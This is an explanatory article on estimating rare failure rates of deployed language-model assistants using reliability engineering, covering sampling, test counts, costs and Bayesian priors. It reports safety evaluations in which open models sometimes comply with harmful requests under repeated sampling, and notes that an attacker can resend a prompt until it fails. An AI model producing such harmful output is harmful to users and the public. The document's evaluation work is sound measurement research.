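# Estimating Rare Failure Rates of Deployed Language Models with Reliability Engineering

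## What is the failure rate of a language model in use?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Companies run such models as chat assistants, customer-service agents and coding tools, some of which serve many millions of people. The failure rate of such a service is the probability that a use drawn at random from its actual uses ends in a failure.

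Software reliability engineering estimates failure rates for conventional programs, such as those that run telephone exchanges, control aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's standard definition of reliability, which is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. To apply this definition to a language model, an assessor must first decide what to count.

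### Demands, failures and the profile of use

A demand is one unit of use on which the system can succeed or fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with workflows built from several models and counts each complete input to the workflow as one demand. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that a prompt and its answer may be the right unit for a narrow task such as classification, but that the whole conversation is the natural unit for settling a billing dispute, which takes several turns. For an agent (a model that carries out a task through a chain of actions), the unit may be the entire task, since the final answer can look correct even if an earlier step was harmful. The failure rate depends on the unit chosen. If each turn fails independently with probability one in a thousand, about one in a hundred ten-turn conversations contains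 a failure.

A failure is an outcome that violates a stated requirement. A grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an outcome is a failure. Reliability engineers call the grader an "oracle", but Littlewood and Strigini (1997) point out in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* that real oracles pass some bad results and reject some good ones.

Exposure is the amount of use over which we count failures. It can be a number of demands, tokens or hours. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example of each main type of software, on-demand and continuous. The protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which acts only when something has gone wrong, had a target of one failure per thousand demands. Flight-control software runs all the time, and its target might be one failure per billion flight hours. A chat assistant is closer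 to the on-demand type.

The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in actual use. It depends on the users as well as the software, so two groups of users can see very different failure rates from the same program. Zhao cites an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If users asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one, about 13% of the answers would be wrong. With the proportions reversed, about 41% would be wrong. A later section discusses the separate problem of describing real use well enough for this purpose.

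### Two sources of chance

Write x for a prompt, P(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and p(x) for the per-prompt failure probability, meaning the share of sampled outputs that fail when someone repeats the same prompt many times. The failure rate q is then the average of the per-prompt probabilities over the profile:

q = Σ P(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

In a multi-turn conversation, the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier answers, so x has to stand for the situation in which the user begins. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls p(x) the "elicitation probability", and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it "query risk".

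In this formula, both the prompt and the model's output are random. Safety evaluations have mostly varied the prompt and sampled only one or a few outputs for each. To measure how much this misses, Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a model should refuse, without adding any tricks to bypass the models' safety training. When each model gave its single most probable answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

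Grading errors could inflate those percentages. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, would by itself put about 63% of requests in the "at least one" column. The requests are also far from a representative sample of ordinary use, so the percentages are of little help in estimating q. The experiment does support the more modest claim that a fixed prompt has a probability of failure rather than a fixed outcome.

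*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reached the same conclusion with fewer samples and more prompts. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. A grading model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. Some of these prompts only switched between refusals and partial answers, so these percentages are not failure rates either.

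Two systems can have the same average failure rate even if their failures are spread differently across prompts. Suppose system A fails with probability one in a million on every prompt. System B fails only on a small group of prompts that make up one demand in 100,000, and it fails on those one time in ten. Both have a failure rate of one in a million, and if every demand is an independent draw from the profile, counting failures cannot distinguish them.

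A user of system B who tries one of the bad prompts ten times has a 65% chance of at least one failure, compared with one in 100,000 for system A. If some event in the news makes the bad prompts ten times as common, system B's failure rate rises about tenfold while system A's doesn't change. However, system B is easier to repair, because a filter on a recognisable group of prompts might remove the whole problem. Sampling one prompt ten million times would give a fair estimate of system A's failure rate, but would almost certainly give an estimate of zero for system B.

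### One failure per million, ten million times a day

The running example is an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day. Its operator tolerates at most one severe failure per million conversations. Each conversation counts as one demand. An assistant at the limit produces an average of 10 severe failures a day, or 3,650 a year.

If each demand fails independently with probability q, the probability of at least one failure in N demands is

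1 − (1 − q)^N, which for small q is very nearly 1 − e^(−Nq).

When the prompts and their individual failure probabilities p(x) are known, the probability of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the terms 1 − p(x), which is the expression Jones and colleagues use. At the limit, the expected number of severe failures in a single day, Nq, is 10. A day without any severe failure then has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and would occur roughly once in 60 years. The count would be between 4 and 16 on about 96% of days.

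The expected number of failures is easily confused with the probability of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues confuse them in a footnote about a service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million risk per query. The expected number is one harmful output a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is 63%. The two are approximately equal only when Nq, the number of queries times the risk per query, is small.

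| Failure rate | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance that a million tests show none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | almost 100% | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 1% | 97% | 99.9% |

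The last column shows a problem for developers. An assistant that will fail ten times a day has a better than one in three chance of passing a million representative tests without a failure, and one that will fail once a day has a nine in ten chance. The next section covers how many tests would be enough.

### Why deterministic programs have failure rates too

Most conventional software makes no random choices, so a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone repairs it. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that probability still applies because nobody knows in advance which inputs cause failures or which inputs users will send next. For such a program, p(x) in the formula above is always 0 or 1, and the failure rate is the total probability of the inputs on which it fails.

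Random sampling lets p(x) take any value between 0 and 1. If a deterministic program handles an input correctly once, it will always do so. But a prompt that makes a language model fail 1% of the time will pass a single test 99% of the time, and it will pass just as often after an attempted repair that has no effect.

Random sampling requires only a small change to the theory. In their 1997 guidelines, Littlewood and Strigini ask testers to define an input broadly enough that the same input always gives the same output, and they concede that real programs often depend on things no one has observed, such as the load on the computer. The definition of x can also include the random numbers used in a model's sampling. The average over the profile is the same, so the statistics of operational testing still apply.

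Results can still vary between runs when the randomness is turned off. At temperature 0 a model always takes the most probable token, but Larsen found that between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label over five runs. Larsen attributes this partly to small differences in graphics processor arithmetic and partly to the grader. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed label did so because of grading noise alone.

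### Looking for faults and measuring a rate

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish "debug testing", which probes software for faults so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which draws demands from the operational profile to estimate the failure rate. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, where the instructor goes back to the manoeuvres the pupil does badly, and operational testing to a driving examination, where the examiner follows a route meant to resemble ordinary driving.

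The classic evidence for distinguishing the two is E. N. Adams's 1984 study of faults in nine large IBM software products. Adams sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to cause a problem. Littlewood reports that about a third of the faults in every product fell into the rarest class, with a mean time of 60,000 months, or about 5,000 years of use. The most frequent class had a mean time of 19 months and contained at most 1.1% of the faults.

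Multiplying each class's share of faults by its rate shows how unevenly the classes contribute to failures. In the first of the nine products, the 34.2% of faults in the rarest class would cause less than 1% of the failures, while the 0.7% in the most active class would cause over 40%. In Zhao's round-number example, removing a hundred faults that each appear once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2.

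Counting faults is a poor way to estimate a failure rate, especially for language models. Frankl and colleagues observe that even in ordinary code "a fault" has no precise meaning, because programmers identify it by the repair they made, and another programmer might have repaired the same failure differently. A language model has no faulty line of code to identify. If a red team (people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses) reports fifty prompts that produce dangerous answers, the list is useful for fixing the model, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often such prompts arrive and how often each one produces a dangerous answer. Zhao considers benchmarks of deliberately hard questions closer to this kind of testing than to a measurement of reliability.

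Frankl and colleagues compared fault-finding and operational testing mathematically by how reliable a program is after the failures found have been repaired, and found cases that favour each. A test designed to provoke failures can also yield a failure rate if the tester knows how to weight the results to reflect actual use. Operational testing of language models has begun. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations to a new model before its release.

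### What a complete claim has to state

Reliability overlaps with safety and security but differs from both. Safety concerns unacceptable harm. An assistant that wrongly refuses one harmless request in twenty is unreliable but may be safe. One that helps someone build a weapon once in ten million conversations is unsafe, even though it is reliable by most measures. The running example counts only severe failures, so reliability and safety are closer there. Security concerns deliberate attacks, for which the operational profile is of limited help because the attacker chooses the prompt. An attacker who finds a prompt that fails on average once in 10,000 samples can send it 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

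A figure such as "one failure per million" therefore means little on its own. Zhao explains what must accompany it, using a hypothetical assistant that answers customers' billing questions. The claim concerns severe failures, graded 3 or higher on a severity scale, which might include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data and a false report that the dispute is resolved. The operator accepts the service only if the 95% confidence upper bound on the probability of a severe failure is below 2.5% per conversation. The procedure used to compute this bound gives a value below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repetitions.

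| Element | Zhao's billing assistant | The running example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | customers, as described by a stated operational profile | everyone who uses the assistant, in their actual proportions |
| Service version | one fixed version, including prompts, retrieval and filters | the same |
| Unit | one billing-dispute conversation | one conversation |
| Severity | grade 3 or higher | severe failures only |
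| Bound | below 2.5% | at most one per million |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Period of validity | a stated period, ending early if service, users or grading change materially | the same |

Zhao also works through a decision in which tests give an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the limit, but the upper bound is above it, so the evidence does not support acceptance. The true rate may still well be low enough. More testing might show whether the billing assistant meets its limit, but the limit in the running example is 25,000 times as strict.

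## How many failure-free tests does it take to bound a rare failure rate?

Showing that Zhao's hypothetical billing assistant meets its 2.5% limit takes 119 test conversations with no severe failures. The running example, whose limit is one per million, needs about 3 million. Both numbers come from the same calculation, which assumes that the tests are independent draws from the operational profile and that the grader makes no mistakes. Later sections cover cases where those assumptions fail.

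### The zero-failure bound

If every test fails with probability p, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An assistant with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Solving for n gives the number of tests for a chosen limit:

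n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/p. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits bounds based on zero observed failures to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Time in which the running example handles the 95% number |
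|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million | 30 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 300 days |

Most safety benchmarks are near the top of this table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, and a clean result on 2,100 prompts would lower the bound to 0.14%. The 0.57% bound is 5,700 times the limit in the running example, and it would apply to ordinary use only if the requests were typical of it, which they aren't. This calculation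 is worth doing before running the test. *RubricWorld* (2026), which is about revising the instructions given to grading models, labels a claim "unsupported" if the sample is so small that even a perfect result couldn't establish it.

Even an assistant whose true failure rate is below the limit may have trouble completing 3 million tests without a failure. If its rate is half the limit, it will fail 1.5 times on average and has only a 22% chance of no failures. At a tenth of the limit, that chance is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the assistant would need a true failure rate of about one in 58 million.

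### When some of the tests fail

The same reasoning works when some tests fail. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. This is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

If 3 million tests produce two failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.67 per million, which is below the limit. With rates this low, the probability of seeing two or fewer failures is e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2), where m is the expected number of failures in the test. This probability equals 0.05 when m is 6.30. Dividing 6.30 by 3 million tests gives a 95% upper bound of 2.1 per million, which is above the limit, so the tests don't show that the assistant meets it.

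With more tests, the failure rate can still be bounded at one per million even if some tests fail. The bound holds with one failure in 4.7 million tests, two in 6.3 million, or ten in 17 million. The extra tests mainly help good assistants pass. With 17 million tests and up to ten failures allowed, an assistant whose true failure rate is half the limit passes about 77% of the time, compared with 22% under the zero-failure rule.

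Most introductory textbooks use an interval based on the normal distribution instead. It adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimated rate, which for rare failures gives an upper bound of (k + 1.645 · √k)/n. For two failures in 3 million tests that is 1.4 per million, which is too low, because an assistant with that rate would produce two or fewer failures 19% of the time, not 5%. With no failures the formula gives a bound of zero, however many tests were run. If an assistant's true rate is exactly at the limit, 3 million tests will produce a bound below that rate about 20% of the time, four times the intended 5%. The two methods agree well when there are many failures, differing by less than 2% at 100 failures.

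### Looking early and starting again

The 5% error rate applies to a plan that the tester fixes in advance, such as "run 3 million tests and accept the assistant if none fails". Checking the results along the way does not raise that rate if the tester uses them only to reject the assistant early.

Extending a test after a failure raises the chance of accepting an assistant that should not pass. Suppose a tester sees one failure in the first 3 million tests and continues to 4.7 million, where one failure would be acceptable. For an assistant exactly at the limit, the probability of acceptance rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions to 6.3 and 7.8 million, each allowing one more failure, raise it to 10.8%, and a tester who keeps extending the test will eventually accept the assistant. To avoid this, the tester can plan the second look in advance and divide the 5% between the two looks, accepting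 after 3.7 million tests with no failures or after 5.6 million with at most one. Each route then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing an assistant at or above the limit.

Even if the developer repairs the assistant after each failed run and gives it a complete new test as a new system, it can eventually pass by luck, because the repairs may have done nothing. In that case, an assistant at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each run and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. This risk is mostly confined to assistants near the limit, since at twice the limit the chance of passing at least once in ten runs is only 2.5%. The risk is much greater if the developer reuses the prompts from the failed run, because a repair aimed at those prompts may leave others untouched. A later section discusses reliability growth models, which address whether tests of earlier versions can count towards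 the latest one.

### A million years of testing

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, but the allowed failure rates are far lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. That limit is about one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

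These figures are optimistic because the test stops at the first failure, and a statistically satisfactory test would have to run longer. Butler and Finelli conclude that designers of life-critical systems must either accept a much less demanding requirement or "give up the notion of experimental quantification".

Littlewood and Strigini's companion paper also appeared in 1993, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the two papers "canonical" on judging software by its record alone. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian approach, the assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. Their best-known result is that a system which has worked for some time without failing has only about an even chance of working for that long again.

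The version for demands takes a few lines. Let the prior be uniform, so that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n tests without failure, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next m demands also pass is the average of (1 − p)^m over that density:

∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), integrating from 0 to 1.

With m = n this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is very close to one half for any large n.

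After 3 million clean tests, the assistant in the running example has a 50% chance of completing its next 3 million conversations, about seven hours of service, without a severe failure. Its chance of completing its first day without one is 23%. Raising that chance to 90% would require 90 million clean tests.

A uniform prior is pessimistic, since it treats a failure rate of 50% as being as plausible as one near zero. The next section covers how far a better-informed prior can improve on it. The uniform prior does help interpret the zero-failure bound, though. Strictly speaking, 95% confidence describes the procedure, not the chance that a particular system meets its requirement, although Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a 19-in-20 chance that the software does. With a uniform prior, however, the assessor can be 95% sure that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which for large n is practically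 the same as the zero-failure bound.

### The exception that language models fit

Butler and Finelli found that the testing time was manageable for a system that seldom receives inputs. Their flight software handled ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so its failure probability per input could be at most 2.8 in 10^15. They then kept each test at a tenth of a second but assumed that the real system received inputs less often. The expected testing time fell from 1.14 million years to 32 years at one input an hour, and to 16 days at one a month. They gave this result little weight because the designer of a flight control system can't slow it down, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

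A chat assistant looks a lot like their exception. Its limit applies to whole conversations rather than tenths of a second. A conversation that takes a person half an hour is much shorter when a program plays the user, and an operator can run thousands at once on the hardware that serves the public. The warning about checking still applies. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a control algorithm that could run about a million cases a second alone, but only 320 a second on each processor core in its test environment, where the program that checked the answers took most of the time.

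### What 3 million conversations cost

The price of a test conversation depends mainly on its length. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial assistants had shared publicly. These averaged 4.62 turns, with 135 tokens per user message and 1,115 per reply. Suppose a test conversation has five turns of that size. The assistant writes about 5,600 tokens and reads about 13,200, because it has to reprocess the earlier conversation at every turn. A second model plays the user, reading 12,500 tokens and writing 675. A grader then reads the whole transcript with 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes a 200-token verdict.

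Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, with half off for batch processing, which suits jobs that can wait. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Sol would cost $1 and $5 at the half-price batch rate that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives for an earlier model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $8 and $40. For each model, the estimate below uses Haiku 5.5 to play the user.

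| Assistant under test | Grader | One conversation | 3 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, batch | Claude Haiku 5.5, batch | $0.003 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, batch | Claude Haiku 5.5, batch | $0.04 | $130,000 | $130 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | Claude Fable 5.2, standard | $0.40 | $1.2 million | $1.2 billion |

These figures are rough and could easily be off by a factor of five. They may be too high because people probably share their longer conversations. In WildChat, an older collection that Yan and colleagues use for comparison, conversations average 1.61 turns with about 520 tokens per reply, so the assistant writes about a seventh as much per conversation. The figures are also based on retail prices, and an operator testing its own model would pay less. On the other hand, they leave out long documents, web searches and the hidden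 reasoning that many models produce (and providers charge for) before they answer.

People can't practically grade all 3 million conversations. At two minutes each, this would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's working time. People can check the conversations that a grading model flags, but that won't reveal the failures it misses, which a later section covers.

Any company that runs a service of this size can therefore test for a limit of one in a million. Testing for one in 10 million would cost between $100,000 and $12 million, which a large developer could afford for an important release. Testing for one in 100 million would cost between $1 million and $120 million. One in a billion is impractical for most purposes, because the test would use the entire service's capacity for 300 days and the limit would apply only to the version tested, which the operator would probably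 have replaced by then. Grading real conversations after release avoids the cost of generating them, but by the time the operator had graded 3 billion, an assistant failing at the limit of one in a million would have harmed or endangered users about 3,000 times.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling "computationally infeasible" for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. That is too pessimistic for showing that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, which takes only 300,000 failure-free tests. It is closer to the truth for estimating the rate itself. Measuring a rate to within about 10% requires around 100 failures, which means 100 million conversations if the rate is one in a million, and a developer may want such estimates for dozens of harmful outputs.

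Kaur assumes, for illustration, a maximum of 100,000 tests and asks how much a result with no failures should shift the odds between two failure rates, one half the other. For the odds to shift by a factor of two, the higher rate must be at least about one in 70,000. Kaur infers that for rates below this threshold, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. But the threshold depends on the maximum number of tests, and with 3 million it falls to about one in 2.2 million. It is easier to reach 3 million tests by sampling conversations than by using a fixed list of prompts that someone has to write.

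### The levels of IEC 61508

Safety standards give some idea of how much reliability engineers in other fields demand. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics, such as shutting down a reactor or opening a relief valve. It defines four safety integrity levels, with separate failure limits for functions that act on demand and those that run continuously. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the failure-free record needed to support each level at 95% confidence.

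| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The running example's target of one severe failure per million conversations is 100 times as strict as the per-demand limit for level 4, the highest level. But the per-demand limits are meant for functions that rarely have to act. An assistant that only just met level 4 would produce 1,000 severe failures a day at 10 million conversations a day. At the same volume, a service that met the running example's target would still fail about once every two and a half hours, which is about 40,000 times the hourly rate allowed for level 1, the lowest level.

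The standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate these numbers for software. Ladkin explains that it applies them to complete safety functions, including hardware, and treats software failures as "systematic" rather than random. For software, it recommends development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the software still inherits a reliability requirement and that demonstrating it should be routine, although they know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately.

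Ladkin and Littlewood are equally critical of clients who simply "put in the numbers". In one of their scenarios, a client wants to use an operating system for a level 3 function and has logs of 100 million hours without a failure, more than three times the requirement. They would not accept this as it stands, because the calculation requires perfect detection of failures, a constant failure rate and a future distribution of inputs identical to the past one, and the client has shown none of these. They also ask that software return to a known state after each use, which an assistant that remembers its users between conversations does not do.

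### Is a rough number worth having?

Ashmore, of the United Kingdom's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks an estimate to within a factor of ten is enough for many decisions. Ashmore's example is a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of one in 100,000 and the backup at one in 100. Engineers who can't measure software often enter an absurdly low failure rate for it, such as 10^−31. C then looks like the weak spot, so they spend their money on it. If the lowest rate they can justify for the program is one in 100, the program and its backup both fail at a rate of one in 10,000. That is ten times C's rate, so the money should go to them instead.

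Kaur defends safety benchmarks on similar grounds. For deciding whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 prompts with no harmful answers are 1.4 times as strong evidence as a single harmful answer would be. Modest tests are therefore well worth running for common failures.

Multiplying the failure rates of two components, as in Ashmore's example, understates how often both fail if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the assistant's model fails once in 10,000 conversations and a separate filter misses one bad answer in 100. If the two are independent, a severe failure gets through once in a million conversations, and 30,000 tests of the model and 300 of the filter would seem to be enough. Butler and Finelli make the standard objection to assuming independence, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program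 on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Similarly, the bad answers a model gives in practice may be the ones a filter tends to miss.

The relevant quantity is the share of the model's own failures in actual use that the filter misses. To bound this share at 1%, the tester needs about 300 such failures, all caught by the filter. If the model fails once in 10,000 conversations, collecting 300 failures takes 3 million conversations, as many as testing the whole assistant directly would take.

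Knowledge from outside the tests can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) starts with the same 3 billion runs for a limit of one in a billion, then uses symbolic reasoning about the code to prove that most inputs can't cause a failure. If the proof covers 99.9% of the inputs that occur in use, the tester only has to show a failure rate below one in a million on the remaining 0.1%, which takes 3 million runs. Operators can rarely prove this kind of thing about a language model's answers, but it may be possible where ordinary code takes over, for instance by sending a fixed reply to a recognised group of prompts. For other prompts, they have to rely on weaker knowledge, such as how earlier versions behaved.

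## Can earlier evidence reduce the number of tests?

A developer testing a new assistant usually knows how the last version behaved, how the new model was trained and which filters surround it. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine this knowledge, expressed as a prior, with the test results. In the running example, this could reduce the number of failure-free tests needed from 3 million to under a million, provided someone can justify the prior.

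### How much the prior matters

Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, introduced formulas that combine the results of random testing with prior assumptions about the failure rate. The usual prior for such a calculation is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

The Beta(α, β) prior is uniform when α = β = 1. Each passed test multiplies the density at failure rate p by 1 − p, so after n tests without a failure the distribution is Beta(α, β + n). The expected failure rate is then α/(α + β + n).

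β acts as a count of passed tests. An assessor who sets β to 2,000,001 instead of 1 credits the assistant with 2 million passed tests that nobody ran. The effect of α can be just as large, but it is easier to overlook.

| Prior | Failure-free tests needed to be 95% sure of at most one in a million |
|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 1, β = 1) | 3.0 million |
| Jeffreys, a standard "uninformative" prior (α = 0.5, β = 0.5) | 1.9 million |
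| α = 0.1, β = 1 | 0.58 million |

The last prior puts a quarter of its probability on failure rates below one in a million, which is easy to miss because its median is about one in a thousand. With no failures, the required number of tests varies by a factor of five across the three priors. If the tests had produced 100 failures, the expected failure rates would differ by less than 1%.

### Stating one belief instead of a whole distribution

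*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that doesn't require the assessor to choose a complete prior. The assessor states a single belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million". Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use a set of priors in their work on language models.

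Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate p is at most ε, and let b > ε be the bound to demonstrate. After n passed tests, the confidence that p is at most b is A/(A + B), where A is the integral of (1 − p)^n with respect to the prior over p ≤ b, and B is the same integral over p > b. The least favourable prior minimizes A and maximizes B.

An assistant with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass n tests. The share θ of the prior, which must lie between 0 and ε, therefore adds least to A if all of it lies exactly at ε. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. It does the most damage just above b, where it counts against the claim while giving the assistant the best chance of passing. The worst-case confidence is therefore

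θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For 95% confidence, n is about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(b − ε). The table gives n for the running example, where b is one in a million and ε is one in 10 million.

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 7.5 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 5.1 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 3.6 million |
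| 90% | 0.83 million | 2.7 million |
| 95% | none | 1.8 million |
| No prior (zero-failure bound) | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, the method requires fewer tests than the zero-failure bound only if θ is above about 56%. If θ is 95%, no tests are needed, because the assessor has already assumed the conclusion. Overstating θ is a serious error because it inflates the reported confidence. An assessor who sets θ at 90% when the evidence supports only 70% will report 95% confidence after 0.83 million tests, when the correct confidence is 83%.

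Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

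With this method, no number of passed tests can support a bound below ε. After a failure, using the prior can also require more tests than having no prior would. The assessor said only that the rate is "at most" ε, so the least favourable prior after a failure puts that belief at the lowest rate allowed, where a failure is almost impossible. Suppose θ is 90% and the assessor is certain that the rate is at least one in a billion. One failure then raises the total number of tests needed from 0.83 million to 7.7 million, compared with 4.7 million without a prior. If the assessor allowed for a rate of zero, no number of tests would be enough.

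The least favourable prior also depends on which quantity is being estimated. Bishop and colleagues wanted the expected failure rate, a single number that engineers could use in calculations for a larger system. With θ at 90% and no tests, the expected rate could be as high as 10%, but about 44,000 passed tests bring it below one in a million. After those tests, the worst-case confidence that the rate is below one in a million would still be only just over 90%. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one quantity to calculate another makes the answer too optimistic. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst case for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

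### What could justify 90% confidence?

A θ of 90% means that nine out of ten assistants with equally good evidence would fail at most once in 10 million conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating θ from similar systems that passed similar checks, using the share that then proved free of safety faults in long use. If a developer starts with a uniform prior for that share, eight comparable releases must all have met the rate for θ to reach 90% for the next one. Showing that a single release met the rate takes about 30 million graded conversations without a severe failure.

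Few developers will have eight comparable releases, since each new model may differ greatly from the last. Training records show what the developer tried to teach the model, and inspecting its internals may reveal how it recognises dangerous requests. Either could be a good reason to expect few failures, but to put a number on that expectation, the developer would need to know how often models with similar records or inspection results had met the rate. Zhao and colleagues observe that most established methods of gaining assurance can't be used for machine learning, which makes operational testing more important.

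Safeguards written in ordinary code are a better basis because engineers can verify them with conventional methods. In the self-driving example, the 90% could come from simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop. An assistant's filters are often learned models themselves, so they need the same kind of evidence as the model they protect.

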